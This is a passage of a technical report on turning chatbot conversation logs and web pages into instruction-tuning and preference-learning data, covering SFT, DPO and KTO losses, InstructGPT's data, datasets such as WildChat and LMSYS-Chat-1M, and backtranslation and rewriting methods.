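# Conversation Logs and Web Text as Training Data for Instruction Tuning and Preference Learning

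## What instruction tuning and preference learning require of their data

Instruction tuning and preference learning are two kinds of training that turn a pretrained language model into an assistant. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. Instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning or SFT, continues that training on instruction-response pairs, each a request and the reply the model should give. Preference learning then uses judgements about which responses are better.

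Neither instruction tuning nor preference learning can use ordinary text as is, and developers get much of the data for both from interaction logs and web-scraped corpora. An interaction log records what a user typed to a model, what the model replied and what the user did next. A web-scraped corpus is text that a crawler has collected from web pages, most of it not written in response to a request.

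A pretrained model continues whatever text it is given, so it may continue a question instead of answering it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of "What is the capital of France?", which such a model may follow with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave a similar example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, the pretrained model GPT-3 might start on gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, as if the request were "text on a random webpage".

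Researchers disagree about how much data it takes to change this. *LIMA* proposed that a model picks up nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, so a fairly small set of examples can teach it the format of an assistant. Lambert accepts that small sets work for chat but argues that they don't for harder skills such as mathematics and code. He puts a good general-purpose set at around a million prompts.

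### The SFT loss

To train on a conversation, developers first flatten it into one string of tokens, with markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Call the prompt with its markers $x$, and the response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with its current parameters $\theta$, gives to a token. The sum runs over response tokens only. Suppose the reply has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The loss is $-\log(0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.9) = 1.02$, and it stays 1.02 however badly the model would have predicted the prompt. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) expresses the same thing as a mask, multiplying each token's term by 1 if it belongs to the assistant and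 by 0 otherwise. In a long conversation every assistant turn then counts, though some developers count only the last.

The model learns to produce the responses it is trained on. The loss has no term for quality, so training makes a wrong or lazy reply more probable just as it does a good one.

This formula needs a prompt and a response, but a web page has no point at which one stops and the other starts. If the developer counts every token on the page, the result is the pretraining loss, which *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (Shi, 2025) defines as the same sum taken over every token of a text, each predicted from all the tokens before it. Training on that loss gives the model more practice at continuing web pages.

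The other option is to treat the whole page as a response and leave the prompt empty. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) did something close to this. It took ordinary instruction data, deleted the instructions, and trained on the responses alone to see how far a model can already process instructions after pretraining. A model can learn from such data what replies look like, but not how a reply should depend on the request. The responses in that experiment were at least written as replies, which a page of product listings was not.

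The loss conventionally excludes the prompt, but some researchers include it. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) counts the instruction tokens too and omits only the turn markers. Shi, whose thesis covers the same method, found that it helped most when instructions were long and outputs short, and when there were few training examples. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) puts one adjustable weight on prompt tokens and another on response tokens; the usual loss sets these to 0 and 1. Neither method makes a bare web page suitable for instruction tuning, because each training example is still a request followed by its reply.

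### Three forms of preference data

SFT can only push a model towards the responses in its data. Preference data also has information about what to avoid, and it comes in three forms.

| Form | One record | Example for the prompt "The sky is" |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pair | prompt, better response, worse response | "blue" over "green" |
| Single mark | prompt, response, good or bad | "green": bad |
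| Graded score | prompt, response, number | "blue": 6 out of 7 |

Some conversions between pairs, scores and marks are easy. Two scored responses to the same prompt make a pair, with the higher-scoring one preferred, although 7 against 6 then looks the same as 7 against 1. A threshold turns scores into marks. Splitting a pair into one good mark and one bad mark is riskier. Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, the documentation for a widely used training library, warns that both responses in a pair may be good or both may be bad. Marks rarely convert into pairs, since that requires one good and one bad response to the same prompt.

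### Learning from pairs

The standard way to use pairs assumes that every response has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x, y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring one response depends on the gap between the two. This is the Bradley-Terry model. Writing $y_w$ for the better response and $y_l$ for the worse,

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x, y_w)}}{e^{r(x, y_w)} + e^{r(x, y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

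where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a probability of one half.

A reward model is a network that estimates $r$. Developers train it to make the observed choices probable, using the loss $-\log \sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant towards higher scores. A penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the assistant close to a frozen copy of its starting point, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

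Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. For any reward, the best assistant under that penalty has a known formula, and solving the formula for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward part is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive to compute. But it depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses the difference between two rewards for one prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels, and what remains is the loss of direct preference optimization, or DPO:

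$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)]\big)$$

where $h_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the log-ratio of a response, which is positive if the model in training finds that response more probable than the reference model does.

The cancellation also explains a demand on the data: both responses must answer the same prompt.

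Suppose that $\beta = 0.1$ and that, partway through training, the chosen response has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected one a log-ratio of −1. The model then assigns the chosen response about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model does, and the rejected one about 0.37 times. The margin is $0.1 \times (2 - (-1)) = 0.3$, so the probability that the chosen response is preferred is $\sigma(0.3) = 0.574$, and the loss is $-\log 0.574 = 0.554$. When training began, both log-ratios were 0 and the loss was 0.693, so the model has moved in the right direction. If the margin were −0.3 instead, the loss would be 0.854, and the pair would change the parameters more, because the update gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly.

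The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 for the chosen response and −4 for the rejected one produce the same loss, 0.554, as any other pair with that difference, even though both responses have become less probable than they were under the reference model. The chosen response in a training pair therefore has to be better than the rejected one, but it doesn't have to be good.

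Preference learning also depends on which model wrote the responses. In the setting Rafailov and colleagues describe, the reference model writes both responses in a pair. Public preference datasets often contain off-policy data, meaning responses written by a different model from the one being trained. If the model that wrote them is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues advise first training the reference model on the chosen responses, to make it more like that model.

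### Learning from single marks

People who use a chatbot seldom compare two answers, though they may react to the one they got. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed a loss for that situation. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. Let $r_\theta$ be the log-ratio of a single response, as in DPO, and $z_0$ the reference point, roughly the average log-ratio of the model's responses in general. With the default weights, the loss is

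$$1 - \sigma(\beta(r_\theta - z_0)) \ \text{ for a good response}, \qquad 1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta)) \ \text{ for a bad one}$$

With the numbers from before and $z_0 = 0$, the good response has a loss of 0.450 and the bad one 0.475. Each loss is calculated separately, so the two responses could belong to different prompts.

KTO, which learns from single marks, did about as well as DPO or better on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, even though a single mark seems to hold less information than a comparison. In one test, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on a preference dataset, keeping only one response per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. GPT-4 preferred KTO's outputs to the dataset's own target answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO trained on the full pairs. The margins of error are nearly 4 points each way, so this is better evidence that the two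 methods perform equally well than that KTO performs better. The unpaired data also came from an existing preference dataset, and training on marks that users leave only when they feel like it may give different results.

KTO almost ignores an example whose log-ratio is very far from the reference point. This helps when someone clicked the wrong button, but it also stops the model from learning from a correct label that is hard for it.

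### InstructGPT's recipe

OpenAI's InstructGPT, announced in January 2022, combined these pieces in what became the standard method. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used about 40 paid labellers and prompts from people using the Playground, a web page for trying out its models. A notice told those users that their prompts might be used as training data. The labellers wrote answers for the SFT step. For the reward model, they ranked four to nine model outputs per prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The last step, reinforcement learning, used only prompts.

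| Training step | Human contribution | Prompts from labellers | Prompts from customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | written answers | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Reward model | rankings | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | none | 0 | 31,144 |

OpenAI's public announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), describes labellers demonstrating good behaviour on prompts that customers submitted. But customers supplied only 11% of the SFT prompts, according to the accompanying paper. The project had to start with prompts written by labellers because few people sent plain instructions to a model that could not follow them. The labellers' total is also somewhat inflated, since the researchers built several training examples from one instruction. Customers' prompts make up most of the data only from the reward model stage onwards.

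The labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. A comparison with other training data is better evidence of what the prompts contributed. Ouyang and colleagues also tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of academic language tasks, using about a million examples from each. Against a model trained only with SFT on some 13,000 prompts, the FLAN version won about 30% of comparisons and the T0 version about 27%. The test prompts came from OpenAI's own customers, which favours OpenAI's data. Still, the academic tasks did not match what those customers asked for. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of their requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%.

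The labels also had limits. Two labellers agreed on which output was better 73% of the time, and they had to guess what the user wanted because other people had written the requests.

Later recipes kept the first two kinds of data and used more of each. The instruction-following version of Olmo 3, an open model family from November 2025, is trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning (*The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, 2026). *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the recipe, reports 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 preference pairs. About one in seven of the SFT examples comes from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The reinforcement learning stage again uses prompts, roughly 100,000 of them for the family's reasoning model according to *Olmo 3* (2025), with rewards from automatic checks and a language model judge.

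### What logs and web pages lack

Interaction logs pair real user prompts with replies, which is the format SFT needs, but there is no assurance that the replies deserve imitation. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify the user messages in WildChat, and about 27% were further attempts at an earlier request with feedback or clarification added. Not all of these indicate a bad reply, since people also change their minds about what they want, but a developer who trains on every logged response will include many that users found unsatisfactory. InstructGPT avoided this problem by taking customers' prompts and paying people to write the answers.

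Conversation logs usually have only one reply per prompt, so preference learning with DPO requires a second response from a person or model. A log may also contain a rating, or a reaction in the user's next message, which is closer to the single label per reply that KTO needs. Replies from another company's chatbot are also off-policy.

Web text has the opposite gap, because the request is usually missing and the SFT loss needs one. People wrote much of this text, often with knowledge that a paid labeller would not have, and it covers far more subjects than any team of 40 could. A developer can supply the missing request through backtranslation, in which a model generates an instruction to which the existing text would be a good response. Most pages also lack any judgement of their quality, or another response to the same request to compare them with. Question-and-answer forums are the main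 exception, since a single page can hold a request, several replies and readers' votes on each.

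## What conversation logs contain and how they become training pairs

Companies that run chatbots have the largest interaction logs but rarely publish them. Open research relies mostly on three public collections: ShareGPT, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat.

ShareGPT consists of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share through a Chrome extension, according to *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026). The research group LMSYS fine-tuned a LLaMA model on about 70,000 of these conversations to make a chatbot, which it announced in *Vicuna*.

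LMSYS then put Vicuna and other models on a free website. Visitors could chat with one model or put the same question to two, and in the Chatbot Arena mode they didn't know which two models they were using. In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) released a million conversations that took place on the site between April and August 2023. The conversations came from about 210,000 IP addresses and involved 25 models. Vicuna was the default, and its 13-billion-parameter version accounts for 49% of the conversations, compared with less than 1% for GPT-4.

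The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) collected WildChat by running two chatbots on Hugging Face, one using GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other GPT-4. Anyone could use them for free, without an account, in exchange for permission to publish the conversations. The first release has about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. A larger release, WildChat-4.8M, continues to the summer of 2025 and includes conversations with newer OpenAI models.

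OpenAssistant often appears beside these three, but it isn't a log, because volunteers wrote nearly all of it, as both user and assistant. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 volunteers took part. One volunteer wrote a prompt, others answered as the assistant, and others ranked the answers. A message can have several replies, so the messages form a tree, and any path down from the first prompt is a conversation. Preference learning can use the ranked replies to the same prompt, which ordinary chat logs lack.

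The drawback is that the volunteers were writing prompts for a dataset and may not have needed the answers. They also preferred writing prompts to answering them, which was harder. Of the 66,497 trees, 52,159 contain only a prompt, and about 11,000 are complete.

### One record, field by field

An early WildChat record contains a request for a film script in the style of the director John Waters, with a character who makes omelettes.

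| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| conversation_id | a 32-character code |
| model | gpt-4 |
| timestamp | 10 April 2023, 00:01:08 UTC |
| conversation | the user's request, then the model's script |
| turn | 1, the number of exchanges |
| language | English, from automatic detection |
| openai_moderation, detoxify_moderation | scores from two toxicity classifiers for each message |
| toxic | false |
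| redacted | whether the curators removed personal data |

Later WildChat releases add the user's country and state, some browser details and a hashed IP address. The hash is a scrambled code that is always the same for a given address, so a researcher can group one person's conversations without seeing the address. Records in LMSYS-Chat-1M have a conversation ID, the model's name, the text, a language tag and moderation results, but nothing to identify the user. A developer can therefore limit, at least roughly, how many conversations each user contributes from WildChat, but not from LMSYS-Chat-1M.

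Neither kind of record has a field for whether the reply was any good.

### What people ask, and who they are

In *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured several collections with the same tokenizer. They also built a new collection, ShareChat, from links that users of five chatbots had posted publicly.

| Collection | Conversations | Exchanges per conversation | Tokens per user message | Tokens per reply | Languages |
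|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 94,145 | 3.5 | 94 | 348 | 41 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 70 | 216 | 65 |
| WildChat-4.8M, non-toxic version | 3,199,860 | 1.6 | 1,993 | 520 | 76 |
| ShareChat | 142,808 | 4.6 | 135 | 1,115 | 95 |

The median conversation in both LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat is a single exchange, which is shorter than these averages suggest. A minority of very long messages raises WildChat's average user message length. The language counts depend on the detector, and Zheng and colleagues found 154 languages in the same LMSYS data.

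English is the most common language in every dataset, making up about half of the first WildChat release and 62% of ShareChat. Spanish comes second in OpenAssistant because well-known figures in Spanish-speaking machine learning promoted the project.

Logged conversations cover varied topics. Zheng and colleagues sorted prompts from 100,000 English conversations into 20 clusters, including five about coding and software and three about unsafe subjects. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) used a language model to label 573,453 English WildChat conversations and found that 34% asked for fiction, including role-play, fan fiction and erotica. The model's fiction labels were right 97% of the time on 300 conversations that the researchers labelled by hand.

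Among WildChat users who asked for fiction, 2% produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. When Gupta and colleagues kept one conversation per user, fiction's share of the conversations fell from 34% to 7.1%. The estimate of how often people want stories from a chatbot therefore depends on whether each conversation or each user counts equally. A model trained on the whole log gets the higher share of fiction, most of which comes from a few heavy users.

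WildChat-4.8M has the same imbalance. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) removed addresses that seemed to belong to shared networks or that had more than 161 conversations. These were 0.2% of all addresses but held 21% of the conversations. *Bowling with ChatGPT* counts nearly 95% of WildChat's users as having a single conversation, although someone whose address changes will look like several users. Hicke and Tomlinson also compared WildChat with about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that WildChat as a whole most resembled Copilot's most active users.

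Some of the traffic is hardly conversation. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, sampled about 1,000 English conversations per month from WildChat-4.8M. In 16% of the sample, people used variants of one template, which went viral in 2023, for writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Another 6% seem to come from a bot in group chats for the game Blockman Go, whose operator had apparently found a free source of GPT replies. Potts and Sudhof estimate that the full release has over 200,000 of these.

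LMSYS-Chat-1M has a different bias. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that its users were mostly hobbyists and researchers trying out new models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) treats the conversations as evaluation sessions, in which adversarial and explicit prompts tend to come early. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) rated WildChat's prompts higher in quality overall and described LMSYS's as shorter, with more edge cases and ill-defined tasks.

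A developer probably could not correct for much of this by balancing the topics. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, trained a classifier to predict which of seven collections a conversation came from, using only the users' words with giveaway markers removed. It was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing, even though two of the seven collections were releases of WildChat.

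They then compared WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT in pairs, using subsets with the same mix of topics, tasks, follow-ups and lengths. Accuracy on each pair fell by only 3 to 6 points, to between 75% and 83%, compared with 50% for guessing. These users therefore differ mostly in how they write, or in what they want at a finer level than the categories capture.

### From log to training pair

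Filtering, removing personal data and replacing replies turn an interaction log into a curated log. The first step is routine cleanup. ShareGPT conversations arrived as web pages, and *clean sharegpt*, a script from LMSYS's training software, converts them to plain text with simple formatting marks. It strips leftovers such as the label of the "Copy code" button, drops a final unanswered question, cuts the conversation at an empty reply, and discards the conversation if the speakers don't alternate. These rules matter because SFT trains the model to reproduce everything in the assistant's turns, including any leftover button labels.

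Keeping only English conversations removes about 22% of LMSYS-Chat-1M and half of the first WildChat release. LMSYS cut long ShareGPT conversations into segments that fit Vicuna's context window, the amount of text the model can process at once. A segment from the middle of a conversation may refer to earlier text that the segment doesn't include.

Curators replace names and other personal details with placeholders, which Suh and Chang found in 28% of the LMSYS conversations and 50% of ShareChat's. A model trained on these conversations could learn to write placeholders in its responses. Suh and Chang deleted them, which works for a classifier but can leave training prompts incomplete, such as a request for a biography with the person's name missing. WildChat-4.8M's curators also scanned for working passwords and access keys.

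Exact copies of conversations are easy to find. Combining the two WildChat releases creates a million of them, because the larger release contains the smaller. Prompts made from a template are harder to find, because each has different text filled in. Zheng and colleagues found two clusters with many such prompts and suspect that scripts submitted them in batches. Potts and Sudhof found the Blockman traffic by searching for a fixed opening line, which is possible only after someone has noticed the line.

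**Toxicity.** WildChat reports that over 10% of its interactions were toxic. The rate depends on the classifier and on whether messages or conversations are counted. OpenAI's moderation tool alone flags 6.05% of WildChat's user messages, compared with 3.08% for LMSYS-Chat-1M and 2.9% for ShareChat. Rates for whole conversations are higher, since one flagged message is enough to count the conversation. Gupta and colleagues report that 17% of English WildChat conversations are flagged by either of two classifiers. On the same two million conversations from *sharetrawl*, a large collection of chatbot conversations, one classifier flagged 1.7% and another flagged 4.8%.

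A toxicity filter also changes the mix of topics. Of the English WildChat conversations labeled toxic, 71% are fiction. By Gupta and colleagues' counts, removing every conversation labeled toxic would lower fiction's share from 34% to about 27%. This would also remove a good deal of harmless genre writing if the classifiers wrongly flag text as often as the figures above suggest.

Filtering quickly shrinks a conversation log, as the counts for WildChat-4.8M show. The first two counts come from the dataset's description, *WildChat 4.8M Full*. The last comes from Hicke and Tomlinson, who filtered the data to study users, not to train models.

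| After removing | Conversations left |
|---|---|
| nothing | 4,804,190 |
| sexual content involving minors | 4,743,336 |
| everything that either toxicity classifier flagged | 3,199,860 |
| shared and extremely busy IP addresses | 2,522,330 |

Some developers will want to keep harmful requests so that the model learns to refuse them, but they will often have to remove the logged reply. In the Vicuna-13B conversations, 15,925 contain a flagged user message and 13,463 contain a flagged reply. For Llama-2-13B-chat, which had safety training, the numbers are 831 and 53.

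A conversation of three exchanges can yield three training examples, each with the earlier messages in its prompt, or just one, from the opening request. Using only the opening request is safer if the developer plans to replace the replies. Liu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the y-axis of a plot to be labelled. If the new reply to the previous message already labels it, the follow-up makes no sense, and training on it would teach the model to answer a complaint about a fault that isn't there. The developer can avoid this by keeping the old reply as context and replacing only the reply to the follow-up.

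### Habits formed on older models

Even a well-chosen prompt comes from someone who was used to a particular chatbot. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, followed 7,955 WildChat users across 139,535 conversations. They looked only at opening prompts and separated what a person asked for from the surrounding wording, such as "can you" or "please".

People kept bringing new tasks but soon stopped trying new wording. Zhu and colleagues fitted curves to data from 2,032 long-term users and estimated that, by their twentieth conversation, a user has made about 14 kinds of request using 3 or 4 kinds of phrasing, most of which they had settled on by the fifth. Early habits also lasted: among people who wrote "please" in one of their first five conversations, the word appeared in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else.

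Some people would say "please" to any machine. Zhu and colleagues tried to allow for this with a statistical model that gives each user their own baseline, and the effect of early use remained. Users who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 provide better evidence that the chatbot itself matters, because they began to vary their wording again. But they chose to switch, perhaps because they wanted to experiment, and Zhu and colleagues don't claim to have shown causation.

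Individual users' habits also changed slowly in Hicke and Tomlinson's Copilot data. Their messages became only 6–10% more complex over six months, while the change across all users was about three times as large, mainly because newcomers behaved differently. A log from 2023 therefore probably records, in part, what people had learned to type to GPT-3.5. Its prompts are real, but users of a newer model may ask for different things in different words.

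### Keeping or replacing the reply

A training set's response generator is the model that wrote its responses. The first WildChat release used GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Ai2 warns that GPT-4's knowledge stopped at September 2021 for most of the collection period and that the model may identify itself as GPT-3. A new model trained on these responses could learn the outdated facts and the wrong name. WildChat-4.8M has newer responses, with GPT-4o generating those in 53% of its conversations, but 18% still come from GPT-3.5 Turbo and the newest model is GPT-4.1-mini. It also includes 122,921 conversations with o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models.

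Zheng and colleagues expected this problem. They argued that the prompts were valuable by themselves and that other models could regenerate the answers. Liu and colleagues tested the idea on 1,000 randomly chosen LMSYS conversations, using GPT-4o-mini to write new replies. A reward model scored the new reply higher 88% of the time. Most of the old replies came from Vicuna, a weak baseline, and a reward model's scores aren't the same as human judgments. Still, 88% is a wide margin for a small, cheap model.

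The alternative is to keep the original replies but select them by which model wrote them. Zheng and colleagues found that 45,000 conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models made better training data than 39,000 user-upvoted replies from open models.

Regeneration is a form of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. For the film script, the curated pair would keep the request from April 2023 and replace GPT-4's script with a current model's. The two scripts could also form a preference pair once someone has judged which is better.

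### Newer logs and coding agents

Collections from 2025 and 2026 include material that older ones left out. ShareChat, whose conversations run to October 2025, preserves the sources that Perplexity and Grok cited and some of the reasoning that Grok and Claude displayed before answering. *@GrokSet* (2026) gathers 182,707 public threads in which people on X talked to Grok. Several people may take part in a thread, so it doesn't split neatly into a user's request and an assistant's reply.

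Coding agent logs differ more from ordinary chat, because the response used for training is a long series of actions with text in between. These models work on a software project by reading files, editing them and running commands, and each step is a tool call. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions, with 229,000 prompts and 2 million tool calls, from developers who had installed a logging tool called Entire.io.

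The logs also show what happened to the work. SWE-chat links each session to the code the developer finally saved, and about 59% of the code agents wrote survived. Survival is a rough measure of quality that doesn't require developers to stop and rate the code. Agents' code survived more often in sessions where the agents wrote nearly all of it, and Baumann and colleagues point out that developers in those sessions may have checked it less.

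*AgentLogs* (2026) argues that SWE-chat favours successful sessions, because developers have to install the tool and save its records. It collects 635,886 sessions from 40,565 popular GitHub projects, nearly all with GitHub's Copilot agent. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) found another 14,789 sessions in chat histories that the tool SpecStory had exported to public projects. The released TraceLab collection omits the prompts and the agents' output, so it cannot provide training pairs.

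Rerunning an agent's work to check it requires the project exactly as it was during the session, which few logs make possible. *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026) began with 8,866 SWE-chat sessions and dropped those with missing files, private dependencies or no real edits, along with developers who had fewer than three usable tasks. That left 206 sessions from 13 developers.

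## How web pages are turned into instructions and responses

Researchers have several ways of making training pairs from web pages, which differ mainly in how much of the page's own wording survives. A short, invented page shows the differences:

> **How to Descale a Kettle**
>
> When we moved to Kent I couldn't believe what the water did to my kettle! Half-fill it with equal parts white vinegar and water, boil, and leave it for an hour. Empty it and rinse twice. Still seeing white flakes? Do it again.
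>
> Shop our water filters, 20% off this week.
>
> FAQ: How often should I descale? Every month.

The useful advice takes up a few sentences. The rest is an anecdote, an advertisement and one real question with a very short answer.

### Extracting questions and answers already on the page

The simplest approach is to look for pages that already contain questions and answers. *MAmmoTH2* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) did this to build WebInstruct, a dataset for reasoning in mathematics and science.

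To find suitable pages, Yue and colleagues trained a small text classifier on 100,000 exam problems from educational websites and 100,000 random pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They used the classifier to find pages that resembled the exam problems, then used GPT-3.5 to select the websites likely to contain such material. They used these selections to retrain the classifier, searched again, and had GPT-4 check the resulting sites. This left 18 million documents.

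Next, simple rules stripped out menus and advertisements, and the open model Qwen-72B copied out any question-answer pairs. Only 30% of the selected documents contained any, for a total of about 5 million pairs. Many of these still had leftover clutter or gave an answer without an explanation. Two open models then cleaned up the pairs and wrote explanations where the page gave none. The final dataset has 10 million pairs, presumably because both models refined the same candidates.

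A classifier trained on exam problems would probably miss the kettle page. If it did get through, the output would include only the FAQ question and its answer, not the descaling instructions.

The refining model might add a few sentences about hard water to the answer "Every month." It writes explanations to fit the answer it was given, so if the page is wrong, the model will tend to justify the mistake. Yue and colleagues accurately describe WebInstruct as mined from the web without distillation from GPT-4, but Qwen and Mixtral wrote many of the explanations.

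The method works well in the field it was designed for. Training on WebInstruct raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition math problems, from 11.2% to 36.7%. In an early test, training on the raw documents brought only limited gains.

### Writing the missing instruction

Backtranslation keeps the page's text as the response, so it can use pages that contain no questions. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) used this method to train an assistant called Humpback.

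They started with 3,200 seed pairs, all highly ranked first exchanges from OpenAssistant, and used them to train a LLaMA model in reverse. Writing $S$ for the seed pairs and $\psi$ for the parameters of this inverse model, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}} = -\sum_{(x, y) \in S} \log p_\psi(x \mid y)$$

This is the SFT loss with the roles swapped. The model sees the response $y$ and learns to predict the instruction $x$.

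The inverse model then wrote instructions for 502,133 passages from ClueWeb, a collection of popular web pages. Each passage was the text under one heading, between 600 and 3,000 characters long. For the kettle page, the instruction might be "How do I get limescale out of my kettle?" The instruction is good, but the response would still include the text about Kent and the water filters.

A second model, trained on the seed pairs to write responses to instructions, therefore rated each pair from 1 to 5. In its prompt, a 5 is reserved for text that looks as if an expert assistant wrote it for this request, a 3 is for helpful text that reads like a blog post, and a 1 is for text with promotional material. The kettle passage would probably get a 1. Li and colleagues then trained a better model on the seed pairs and the best-scoring web pairs, and used it to score all the web pairs again. After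 two rounds, they kept the 41,821 pairs (about 8%) that scored at least 4.5.

Every training example included a sentence marking its origin. Seed examples had "Answer in the style of an AI Assistant", and web examples had "Answer with knowledge from web search".

The scoring turned out to be essential. When Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on unfiltered pairs, adding more of them didn't improve its replies, and without the seed pairs it sometimes made the model worse. Adding more high-scoring pairs steadily improved performance. High-scoring pairs alone worked no better than seed pairs alone, but combining the two worked much better than using only seed pairs.

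But the scorer was not very good. One of the researchers labelled 250 pairs by hand and judged 20% of them high quality.

| Scorer | Share of its picks that were good | Share of the good pairs it found |
|---|---|---|
| First-round model | 44% | 9% |
| Second-round model | 52% | 44% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 92% |

If the same rates hold for the full dataset, nearly half of the pairs picked by the second-round model were poor. Training on the picked pairs still helped, so raising the share of good pairs from a fifth to a half seems to be enough.

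The typical failure is an instruction that doesn't quite fit the text. For example, one passage from a sports coaching business includes the line "We recommend an 8 or 12 Session program". The inverse model wrote an instruction in which the owner of the business asks what to put in materials for parents. The passage is an example of such materials, not advice on what they should contain, so a model trained on this pair would learn to answer a slightly different question from the one it was asked.

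Some kinds of response are also rare on the web. Humpback couldn't draw a cat in text characters or write a sentence in which every word starts with Y.

### Rewriting the page as a reply

Li and colleagues discarded badly written pages. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation*, rewrote them instead. They took pages from Dolma, an open corpus with far more text than ClueWeb but less selection. They generated instructions and scored the pairs as before, and 13.6% got a 5. They then had Llama-2-70B-chat, a model already trained as an assistant, rewrite each page as a reply to its instruction. They prompted it to copy text where possible and try not to add new facts.

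The kettle page might lose its anecdote and advertisement and become: "To descale your kettle, half-fill it with equal parts white vinegar and water, bring it to the boil and leave it for an hour."

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the rewriting model uses the page or simply writes what it already knows. They had the same model answer the same instructions without the page, which is plain distillation, and compared the sets of text using MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1 that rises as two collections of text become more alike. Two separate samples of distilled replies scored 0.960 against each other. Rewritten text scored 0.340 against distilled replies, and raw web text scored 0.034. Rewriting therefore makes a page much more like the model's own replies, but a large difference remains.

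MAUVE compares whole collections of text rather than individual answers, so it can't show whether a rewritten answer kept the page's facts. A training experiment is better evidence that the page helps. Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-2-70B on 25,600 rewritten replies and, separately, on 25,600 distilled replies to the same instructions. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The model trained on rewritten replies won 90.2% of comparisons, and the one trained on distilled replies won 87.6%.

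Rewriting also helped more than filtering. With 51,200 pairs, the win rate was 87.4% after filtering alone, 90.5% after rewriting alone, and 91.7% after both.

Rewriting can add invented content. One page contains a single sentence from Apple, announcing that it has completed its purchase of the music app Shazam. The rewritten version is a full press release that quotes the chief executives of both companies, though the source contains no quotations from either. The pair had scored 5 before it was rewritten.

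Other additions are harder to notice. An article about San Jose's light rail mentions extensions to several outlying areas, but the rewritten version partly blames low ridership on the system mainly serving downtown and nearby neighbourhoods. The prompt's request not to add facts did not prevent either change, and a reader who sees only the finished pair cannot spot them.

### Using the page as material or as a draft

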